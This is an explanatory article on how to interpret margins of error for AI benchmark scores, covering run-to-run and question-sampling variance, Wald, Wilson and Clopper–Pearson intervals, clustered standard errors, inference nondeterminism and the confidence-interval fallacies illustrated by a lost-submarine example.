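# Confidence intervals, credible intervals and run-to-run variation in benchmark scores

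## What a benchmark score estimates and why it varies

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers test AI models on it, and a model's *score* is the share of questions it answers correctly. A *run* is one pass through all the questions and produces one score. Some publishers report the score with a margin, such as 80% ± 8. The same notation can represent several kinds of interval, such as a confidence interval or a Bayesian credible interval, which mean different things. To interpret any of them, a reader first has to know which quantity the interval is about.

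Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a developer reports a score of 80% ± 8 on it. A reader could take the claim to be about any of these:

1. *Fixed-benchmark accuracy*, the average score the model would get over endless runs on these same 100 questions.
2. *Population accuracy*, the average score it would get over endless questions of the kind the benchmark samples.
3. *The score of the next run*, the number that will come out if somebody puts the model through the same 100 questions again tomorrow.

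The two accuracies are fixed numbers that nobody knows exactly. The next score would be uncertain even to someone who knew both accuracies exactly, just as the next toss of a coin is uncertain to someone who knows the coin is fair.

*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls fixed-benchmark accuracy "benchmark accuracy" and population accuracy "generalized accuracy". It notes that evaluators may not make clear which one they are estimating, and that two models can differ significantly in one but not the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that fixed-benchmark accuracy is the right target only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know about an ability,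 and for them the questions are only a sample. The next run's score matters to anyone who tries to reproduce a published result and gets 77%.

The number after a ± sign can mean different things. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports one coding agent's score on a set of 500 software-repair tasks as 31.4 ± 1.0%, where 1.0 is the standard deviation of the scores from ten runs on the same tasks. Elsewhere, the number after ± is often half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

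### Notation and a few statistical terms

Number the questions from 1 to $N$; here $N = 100$. Question $i$ has a success probability $p_i$, the chance that the model answers it correctly in any one run. Write $Y_{ir} = 1$ if run $r$ answers question $i$ correctly and $Y_{ir} = 0$ if it does not. The score of run $r$ is then

$$S_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{ir},$$

and fixed-benchmark accuracy is the average of the 100 values of $p_i$. Population accuracy, written $\mu$, is the average of $p$ over all the questions the benchmark's authors might have used.

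The *mean* of a varying quantity is its long-run average. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean, and its *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, which brings the spread back to the original units. For a single answer the arithmetic is short. $Y_{ir}$ has mean $p_i$. With probability $p_i$ it lies $1-p_i$ above its mean, and with probability $1-p_i$ it lies $p_i$ below, so its variance is

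$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

This is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It peaks at 0.25 when $p_i = 0.5$.

The *binomial distribution* describes the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$, such as the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses. Its mean is $np$ and its variance is $np(1-p)$.

A *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. For a benchmark score, it depends on what counts as repeating the sample. Running the same questions again gives one standard error, and writing 100 new questions and running those gives another. Both are correct, but they measure different kinds of variation.

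### Runs on the same questions

Here is the invented benchmark in full. The model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly in every run and 10 of them wrongly in every run. It gets each of the remaining 20 right half the time. Fixed-benchmark accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{70 \times 1 + 10 \times 0 + 20 \times 0.5}{100} = 80\%.$$

Only the 20 uncertain questions can change the score between runs. The number of correct answers is 70 plus a binomial count with $n = 20$ and $p = 0.5$, whose variance is $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2 questions, or 2.2 percentage points of score. The score is always between 70% and 90%.

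The general rule follows from the fact that variances of independent quantities add. If the answers to different questions are independent within a run, then on a fixed set of questions

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_r) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{N}.$$

In the example, the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, and $\sqrt{0.05/100}$ is again 2.2 points. This is *run-to-run variation*, the spread of scores across repeated runs of the same model on the same questions with the same settings. The independence assumption is usually reasonable because the software generates each answer separately. But a fault that affected the whole run, such as a server cutting off long answers for an hour, would shift many answers' scores in the same direction and make the true spread larger than the formula gives.

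### Fresh questions

Run-to-run variation does not account for the other questions a benchmark could have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for them by assuming that the benchmark's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. Under that assumption, a score on 100 questions provides information about $\mu$, just as a poll of 1,000 voters provides information about an electorate. Machine learning researchers have long made a similar assumption. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they suppose that test items come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and treat the error they measure on the test as an estimate of the expected error over that distribution.

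Now pick one question at random from the population and let the model answer it once. Chance enters twice, in the choice of question and in the answer. The distance of the result $Y$ from population accuracy splits accordingly:

$$Y - \mu = (p - \mu) + (Y - p).$$

The term $p - \mu$ records how much easier or harder than average the question is for this model, and $Y - p$ records how the answer turned out on the day. Square both sides and take averages. The cross term drops out, because for any given question $Y - p$ averages zero. What remains is

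$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{question part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{run part}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the population. Statisticians know this as the law of total variance. Miller's names for the two parts are the variance of the conditional mean and the mean conditional variance, while Wang calls them data variance and prediction variance. For a score on $N$ independently drawn questions, divide everything by $N$.

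Let the population in the example have the same mix as the benchmark, so that $\mu$ is also 80%. Seventy percent of questions then lie 0.2 above the mean, 10% lie 0.8 below it and 20% lie 0.3 below it, and the question part is

$$0.7 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.11.$$

Adding the run part of 0.05 gives a total variance of 0.16, so scores on fresh sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16/100}$, or 4.0 points. The part of this spread that comes from which questions were drawn is *question-sampling variation*. On its own, it would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.11/100}$, or 3.3 points. This does not sum with the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points to give 4.0, because only variances add. The developer's ± 8 is about twice 4.0, the usual margin for a 95% interval, so it applies to population accuracy and includes the variation from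 drawing fresh questions.

A model answers a randomly drawn question correctly on a single attempt with probability $\mu$, so the total variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$ whatever the mix of questions. For $\mu = 0.8$, this is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. An evaluator can estimate the total from the score alone, but not how it splits into its components, as three populations with the same accuracy show.

| Questions in the population | Question part | Run part | Spread on the same 100 questions | Spread on fresh sets of 100 |
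|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 70% always right, 20% half the time, 10% never | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 80% always right, 20% never | 0.16 | 0 | 0 points | 4.0 points |

A single run that scores 80% gives 80 ones and 20 zeros in every row of the table, so an evaluator has to ask the model the same questions at least twice to learn which row describes it.

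Averaging $R$ runs on the same questions divides the run part of the variance by $R$ but doesn't change the question part, so the variance of the averaged score as an estimate of population accuracy is $(0.11 + 0.05/R)/100$. Ten thousand runs of the example would estimate fixed-benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but the standard error for population accuracy would still be 3.3 points.

### How far to trust the population

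In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same variance split to 16 models on 99 programming problems, chosen because they were the most recent public ones on the practice site LeetCode. They concede that these problems are a census of one period rather than a random sample, call the population reading "an idealisation", and also report results for the fixed set of problems. The same caveat applies to most benchmarks. A margin of error for population accuracy covers only the chance variation from sampling similar questions. It doesn't account for a benchmark whose questions are systematically easier than the ones a user cares about.

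Questions may also not be independent of each other. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller gives a correction for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test of this type, the correction roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. The 100 invented questions are independent, so the simple formulas hold for them.

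Educational testers describe the choice of target using generalizability theory, a framework for splitting a score's variance by source. An analyst declares a source *fixed* if only the particular items used matter and *random* if they stand for others like them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, applies this to a panel of three rating models. Declaring the panel fixed rather than random raises one reliability coefficient from 0.90 to 0.96, but the higher figure holds only for claims about those three models. Likewise, treating benchmark questions as fixed gives a smaller margin of error but limits the claim to those questions.

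### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the run part comes from how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

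That ought to make every run identical, but it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of chips and the number of questions processed together, and found that benchmark accuracy changed even with random sampling switched off. They attributed this to rounding combined with the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also attributes the variation to rounding, but combined with changing batch sizes rather than processor timing. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, the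 size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The team asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions the same at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

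Agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, have further sources of variation. A command may take longer than last time, or a tool may return something different, and the model bases its next step on the result. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and end in different solutions. Grading by another language model can add more variation. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, argues that temperature 0 does not by itself make such a grader's verdicts reproducible.

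Run-to-run variation, as defined above, holds the wording of the prompt and every other setting fixed. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Angelika Romanou and colleagues account for changes in wording with a separate third term when they split the variance.

Setting the temperature to 0 can remove the run part without reducing the standard error for population accuracy. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at temperature 0. In the running example, suppose that at temperature 0 the model always gets ten of the 20 uncertain questions right and always gets the other ten wrong. This moves the model from the middle row of the table to the bottom row. Its score is now the same on every run, but the standard error for population accuracy is still 4.0 points.

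### Two meanings of probability

The probabilities so far have been long-run frequencies, so $p_i = 0.5$ means that over endless runs the model gets question $i$ right half the time. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, as when someone is 95% sure that a model's population accuracy lies between 72% and 88%. Population accuracy is a fixed number that either lies in that range or doesn't, however often the benchmark is rerun, so the 95% measures the person's confidence given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a physical concept of probability, which applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, from an agent's degree of confidence. Long-run frequency is one account of the physical concept. Frequentist statisticians, who developed the confidence interval, assign probabilities only to the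 results of repeatable procedures, while Bayesian statisticians, who use the credible interval, also assign them to unknown constants.

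## Confidence intervals: a guarantee about the procedure

Population accuracy is constant, but a developer who wrote 100 new questions would get a different score and therefore different interval limits. We can calculate how often limits produced this way would contain the population accuracy. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman built the theory of confidence intervals on that calculation in the 1930s. According to Lehmann (1994), in *Jerzy Neyman*, the framework Neyman developed that decade, which also covered hypothesis testing and survey sampling, became the dominant approach to theoretical statistics.

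### Neyman's definition

Scientists were already in the habit of reporting an estimate plus or minus its standard error. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, set out to give the habit an exact meaning. In benchmark terms, let $X$ be the number of correct answers. A procedure is a pair of functions $L$ and $U$, chosen before anyone sees the data, that turn any count $X$ into a lower and an upper limit. It is a 95% confidence procedure for population accuracy $\mu$ if

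$$P_\mu\big(L(X) \le \mu \le U(X)\big) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every possible } \mu.$$

The subscript means that the probability is calculated assuming $\mu$ is the true accuracy. For a given $\mu$, the left-hand side is the procedure's *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the target.

$X$ is the only random quantity in the formula, so the limits vary while $\mu$ stays fixed. Neyman compared a constant like $\mu$ to the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no experiment could change.

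The definition requires coverage for every possible $\mu$ because the evaluator doesn't know $\mu$. Someone who reported "70% to 90%" for every model would have 100% coverage with a model whose accuracy is 80% but zero coverage with one whose accuracy is 95%, so that procedure fails the definition. Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who can't control what the gamblers bet on but has arranged the game so that the bank wins equally often whatever they choose.

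The long-run guarantee also covers intervals computed for different problems. A laboratory that publishes 1,000 intervals at the 95% level, for different models on different benchmarks, can expect about 950 of them to contain the true values they estimate. As Neyman himself specified, this holds only if the probability model behind each interval is right. He also denied that the 95% applies to a single interval once the statistician has computed its limits, and people still disagree about what to believe about a computed interval.

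### Building an interval by inverting a test

The definition doesn't specify how to find $L$ and $U$. Neyman showed that finding them is equivalent to designing a set of tests, one for each accuracy the model might have. To test a candidate accuracy, the evaluator chooses in advance a set of surprising counts whose total probability would be 5% if the candidate were true. The evaluator rejects the candidate if the observed count is in that set. The confidence interval consists of all the candidates that the evaluator doesn't reject.

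The interval leaves out the true accuracy only if the evaluator rejects that value, which happens in 5% of samples. The test for every candidate has the same 5% error rate, so the coverage is 95% whichever candidate is the true one.

The evaluator can compute an interval from the 80 correct answers out of 100 by testing candidate values for the population accuracy. A candidate is rejected if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of a count as high as 80, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count as low as 80. If population accuracy were 70%, the binomial distribution gives a 1.6% chance of 80 or more correct answers, so the evaluator rejects 70%. If it were 75%, the chance would be about 15%, so 75% stays. The chance reaches 2.5% at 70.8%, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is 87.3%, where the chance of 80 or fewer correct answers falls to 2.5%. The range from 70.8% to 87.3% is called the *Clopper–Pearson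 interval*, after C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published the method in 1934.

Before computers, binomial sums were laborious, and statisticians replaced them with the normal distribution. This is the bell curve that, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows. It has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Write $\hat p$ for the observed score, $n$ for the number of questions and $p_0$ for a candidate accuracy. The evaluator then keeps $p_0$ if

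$$\frac{|\hat p - p_0|}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} \le 1.96.$$

The denominator is the standard error that the score would have if $p_0$ were the true accuracy. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p_0$, and its two solutions are the limits of the *Wilson interval*, published by Edwin B. Wilson in 1927. With $z = 1.96$, they are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

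For 80 out of 100, this gives 71.1% to 86.7%.

The most common interval uses one further shortcut. It puts the observed score into the standard error in place of each candidate, which gives

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

or 80% ± 7.8, from 72.2% to 87.8%. Statisticians call this normal-approximation interval the *Wald interval*. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace it back to Laplace in 1812. Miller recommends it for language model benchmarks, and it is where the developer's ± 8 comes from.

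### Why the three intervals differ

All three methods invert a test, but the tests differ. The Wald test uses a standard error of 4.0 points for every candidate accuracy, while the Wilson test calculates the standard error from the candidate. If population accuracy were 87%, the standard error would be 3.4 points and a score of 80% would lie 2.1 standard errors below 87%, so the Wilson test rejects that candidate. The Wald test keeps it because 80% is only 1.75 of its larger standard errors away. At a candidate of 71.5%, the Wilson test's standard error is 4.5 points, so it keeps the candidate and the Wald test rejects it. The Wilson interval therefore sits lower than the Wald interval without being wider.

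Agresti and Coull point out that the middle of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed score and 50%. With 100 questions, the weights are 100 and 3.84, which puts the middle at 78.9%. They also offer a version that is easier to remember, which adds two correct and two wrong answers to the data and then uses the Wald formula. With 82 correct out of 104, this gives 71.0% to 86.7%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

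The Clopper–Pearson interval extends further than the Wilson interval at both ends because it counts the full probability of the observed result. With 80 correct answers, the exact chance of "80 or more" includes the whole probability of exactly 80, while the area under a smooth curve cut at 80 includes only about half of it. The exact test therefore gives a larger p-value for the same result and rejects fewer candidate values.

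### Coverage in 1,000 repetitions

Suppose 1,000 teams each draw 100 fresh questions from the invented population, where the model's accuracy is 80%, run the model once and compute an interval. A team that scores 75% reports a Wald interval of 66.5% to 83.5%, which contains 80%, while a team that scores 88% reports 81.6% to 94.4%, which lies entirely above it.

Since the number of correct answers is binomial, the expected results need no simulation:

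| Interval | Limits for a score of 80% | Scores whose interval contains 80% | Teams whose interval contains 80% | Teams whose interval is too low | Teams whose interval is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 72.2% to 87.8% | 72% to 86% | 933 | 20 | 47 |
| Wilson | 71.1% to 86.7% | 73% to 87% | 941 | 34 | 25 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 70.8% to 87.3% | 72% to 88% | 967 | 20 | 13 |

None of the methods reaches exactly 950, and the Wald interval falls furthest short. Its standard error shrinks as the score approaches 100%, so a team with a luckily high score also gets an interval that is too narrow. Most of the Wald intervals that miss 80% therefore make the model look better than it is.

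Coverage also changes with the true accuracy, sometimes abruptly. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that with 100 trials the nominal 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage when the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% when it is 0.107. If the proportion is a benchmark error rate, these correspond to accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%. The drop comes from a single score, 94%, which occurs about 4% of the time. Its interval starts at about 89.35%, so it contains the first accuracy but not the second.

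A test with 100 questions has only 101 possible scores and so only 101 possible intervals. Coverage jumps when the true accuracy moves past the end of one of them. Brown and colleagues note that no method can avoid such jumps unless it adds randomness to the limits. Adding questions can also lower coverage. At a true proportion of 0.2, equivalent to an accuracy of 80%, they found that Wald coverage was 94.6% with 30 trials and 92.8% with 98.

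With counts, coverage cannot equal exactly 95% at every accuracy, as Neyman's definition requires, and statisticians disagree about what to require instead. Some want coverage of at least 95% at every accuracy. Clopper–Pearson guarantees this, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Others want coverage close to 95% on average. Agresti and Coull favor the average, arguing that most people who use a 95% interval are thinking of its typical performance, not its worst. Averaging over all true proportions from 0 to 1 with 100 trials, they found mean coverage of 96.5% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.1% for Wilson and 92.2% for Wald.

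With 100 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage falls well below its average at a true proportion of 0.998, to 83.8%. The problem affects only a small part of the range, and for a model near 80% the Wilson interval is the better choice. An evaluator who expects almost no errors and needs at least 95% coverage even there has a reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson limits.

### Which accuracy the usual interval is about

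Each team in the thought experiment drew its own questions. The usual formulas apply to this kind of repetition because $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ estimates the total variance of a score. They therefore give intervals for population accuracy, if the questions can be treated as a random sample.

If the 1,000 teams all ran the same 100 questions, the Wald interval would contain the fixed-benchmark accuracy, which is also 80% in the example, in about 99.9% of runs. The interval is much wider than necessary for that target, because the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.2 points would justify a margin of ± 4.4 points.

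The 95% coverage for population accuracy is an average over all the question sets that could have been drawn, and it doesn't hold for each set separately either. Suppose the benchmark happened to have an easier set, on which the model always gets 78 questions right and two wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Fixed-benchmark accuracy on this set is 88%. The Wald interval contains the population accuracy of 80% only when the score is 86% or lower, so it would miss in about three-quarters of runs on this set.

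### Small benchmarks and near-perfect scores

Many recent benchmarks are small because expert-written questions are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated how small benchmarks affect the usual interval. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. Because they knew the true accuracy behind every set, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

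In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the nominal 95% Wald interval had 92.5% coverage at 100 questions, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated for the same uniform mix of accuracies. Agresti and Coull also found that mean Wald coverage drops to 87.5% with 30 trials and 64.1% with five, while Wilson coverage stays between 95% and 96%. In the simulations, Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals stayed close to nominal coverage at every size. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, fell below it much as the Wald intervals did.

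These averages overstate the problem for a model with middling accuracy, because a uniform mix includes many accuracies close to 0 or 1, where the Wald interval does worst. At an accuracy of 80% with 100 questions, coverage falls short by 1.7 percentage points. However, Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, and report much the same behaviour.

The Wald interval fails most clearly on a perfect score. If a model answers all 100 questions correctly, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 96.4% to 100%. With 15 questions, the Wilson interval for a perfect score starts at 79.6%. The Wald interval also fails for any imperfect score above about 96% on 100 questions, because its upper limit exceeds 100%. Bowyer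 and colleagues found both faults in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use and on a 15-question mathematics competition.

On large benchmarks, the choice of formula often makes little difference. For 800 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wald interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and the Wilson interval is 77.4% to 82.4%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

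Even with hundreds of questions, though, the Wald interval can be unreliable when a model makes very few mistakes. Brown and colleagues calculated Wald coverage of only 79.2% for 592 trials and a true proportion of 0.005. A model with 99.5% accuracy would make about three mistakes on a benchmark of that size. In about a fifth of samples it would make one mistake or none, and the whole Wald interval would then lie above 99.5%. Using the Wilson interval from the start avoids having to decide how many questions are enough, and software makes this easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that computes Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals from a table of marked answers.

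### Questions that come in groups

Switching from Wald to Wilson doesn't help if the questions are not independent. Suppose 100 questions came as 20 reading passages with five questions each, and the model got all five right when it understood a passage and all five wrong when it misread one. A score of 80% would mean it understood 16 of the 20 passages. The standard error would be $\sqrt{0.16/20}$, or 8.9 points, instead of the 4.0 points for 100 independent questions. If population accuracy were 80%, a Wald interval that assumed independence would contain it only about 60% of the time.

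Miller's correction for such groups, the *clustered standard error*, uses the data to measure how strongly the answers within a group go together. Write $s_{ic}$ for the mark on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ for the overall score. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s),$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error. Each product compares two questions from the same group. It is positive if the model did better than average on both or worse than average on both, and negative if it did better on one and worse on the other. If the answers within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they always agree, each group counts as a single observation, as in the example with the passages.

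Besides DROP, Miller computed both standard errors for RACE-H, another reading test, and for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of independent questions that would produce the clustered standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
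|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |

On DROP, the 95% margin grows from ± 0.9 to ± 2.6 points, so a two-point lead over a fixed target score would exceed the first margin but not the second. The margin on RACE-H changes little, partly because that benchmark has only three or four questions per passage.

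The clustered formula still relies on the normal approximation, which requires a large number of groups. In the example with 20 passages, the formula raises coverage from about 60% to about 92%, the same as a Wald interval for 20 independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues tested the correction in a second set of simulations, where a model's accuracy varied between groups. With little data, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its nominal coverage. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent questions, also failed. Only a Bayesian interval built on a model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

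That test was demanding, and it favoured the Bayesian method, whose assumptions matched how the data were generated. The settings imply an average correlation of about 0.6 between answers in the same group. For groups of equal size $m$ with correlation $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Applying this formula to Miller's figures gives correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Strong clustering therefore occurs in practice, but those benchmarks have hundreds of groups, and the clustered standard error is much more reliable with hundreds of groups than with 20.

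Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. If an evaluator runs the invented benchmark ten times and treats the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent questions, the formula gives a margin of ± 2.5 points. The benchmark has only 100 different questions, and the correct margin for population accuracy is ± 6.6 points. Miller avoids the mistake by averaging the answers to each question first and computing the standard error from the 100 averages. Chandrahas's library avoids it with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups instead of single answers.

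## Can one be 95% sure that a reported confidence interval is right?

The developer's Wald interval for population accuracy runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. Many readers would conclude that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. About 95% of the intervals this procedure produces contain the true value.
2. The procedure produced the interval from 72.2% to 87.8%.
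3. Nobody knows anything that makes this interval more or less likely to be right than the others.
4. Therefore, this interval has about a 95% probability of containing the true value.

In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the term *fundamental confidence fallacy* for inferring the probability that one computed interval is right from the procedure's success rate. The success rate is sound if the statistical model is right, apart from the small shortfalls in coverage described earlier, and nobody disputes that the developer used the procedure. But the argument also assumes that nobody knows anything else relevant. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) attributes a version of the argument to the statistician Ronald Fisher and includes the same condition, that neither the data nor earlier knowledge may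 make the observed interval more or less likely to be right than the others that could have come up.

### Neyman's refusal

Neyman rejected the conclusion even when the condition holds, because nothing in the statement "population accuracy lies between 72.2% and 87.8%" varies. In 1937 he asked whether the probability that an already computed interval contains the true value equals the confidence level, and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

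*Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares the mistake to a faulty substitution. Stephen Douglas could have become the 16th president of the United States, and Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president, but it doesn't follow that Douglas could have become Abraham Lincoln. Likewise, the 95% probability statement is about limits that vary from sample to sample, and it can become false when someone replaces those limits with the numbers from one sample.

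Neyman wanted intervals to guide action. In 1941 he described using one as a decision to "behave as if we actually knew" that the true value was inside it, and denied that this involved any belief. For example, a company could buy a model only if its lower Clopper–Pearson limit is above 70%, which on a 100-question benchmark requires a score of at least 80%. In the long run, it would buy at most 2.5% of the tested models whose true accuracy was 70% or lower. But the company can't tell from that guarantee how sure to be that a particular model it has bought is better than 70%. The statistician Arthur Bowley made this complaint when Neyman presented the theory in 1934, and wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick".

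### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues adapted an example from older statistical literature to show how much an analyst may know beyond the confidence level. A 10-metre submersible is lost in deep water, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to its hatch. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, with every point equally likely. The hatch is exactly halfway along, so neither bubble can be more than 5 metres from it. If the bubbles are $d$ metres apart, the hatch must lie within $5 - d/2$ metres of their midpoint, and every position in that stretch fits the data equally well. The stretch is 9.5 metres long when the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, but only 1 metre long when they are 9 metres apart.

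Four statisticians each propose a 50% interval centred on the midpoint:

- The *sampling-distribution* interval extends 1.46 metres each way, because over all possible pairs of bubbles the midpoint is that close to the hatch half the time.
- The *nonparametric* interval runs from one bubble to the other. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half of all pairs straddle it.
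- The *most powerful* interval is the same as the nonparametric one if the bubbles are less than 5 metres apart, and otherwise covers all the possible positions. It includes wrong positions less often than the other three do, which makes it the best of them by Neyman's standards.
- The *Bayesian* interval is the middle half of the possible positions.

When the bubbles are $d$ metres apart, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within $5 - d/2$ metres of the hatch. If they are 0.5 metres apart, the midpoint can be up to 4.75 metres from the hatch in either direction, so the sampling-distribution interval contains the hatch in $1.46/4.75$, or 31%, of such cases. The other figures are calculated the same way.

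| Procedure | Interval, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Contains the hatch | Interval, bubbles 9 m apart | Contains the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-distribution | ± 1.46 m | 31% | ± 1.46 m | 100% |
| Nonparametric | ± 0.25 m | 5% | ± 4.5 m | 100% |
| Most powerful | ± 0.25 m | 5% | ± 0.5 m | 100% |
| Bayesian | ± 2.38 m | 50% | ± 0.25 m | 50% |

Over all pairs of bubbles, the intervals from each of the four procedures contain the hatch 50% of the time. But when the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the nonparametric interval certainly contains the hatch, so a rescuer who says he is 50% sure of it is making a mistake.

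Morey and colleagues use the same example against two other common readings. The *precision fallacy* is the belief that a narrow interval means precise knowledge. The nonparametric interval is narrowest when the bubbles are close together, which is when the rescuers know least. The most powerful interval runs from 1 to 1.5 metres both when the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5 metres and when they are at −3.5 and 6 metres. It has a 5% chance of containing the hatch in the first case and is certain to contain it in the second.

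The *likelihood fallacy* is the belief that values inside the interval are more plausible than values outside it. With bubbles 0.5 metres apart, the nonparametric interval leaves out 95% of the hatch's possible positions, even though these fit the data as well as the positions it includes. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the interval includes 8 metres where the hatch cannot be.

### Relevant subsets and reference classes

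Sorting the pairs of bubbles by distance produces groups with different coverage. Statisticians call such groups *relevant subsets*. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, give a formal condition. Let $\gamma$ be the coverage of the procedure, $I$ the interval, $\theta$ the unknown parameter and $R$ a feature that the analyst can see in the data. The feature is relevant if there is some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

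$$P_\theta(\theta \in I \mid R) \ge \gamma + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

or if the coverage given $R$ is at most $\gamma - \varepsilon$ for every $\theta$. The condition has to hold for every $\theta$ because the analyst doesn't know the true one. The complete data set, for instance, doesn't usually qualify as a feature. Given all the data, the interval is certain to be right for some values of $\theta$ and certain to be wrong for others, so the analyst learns nothing about which way to adjust the 95%.

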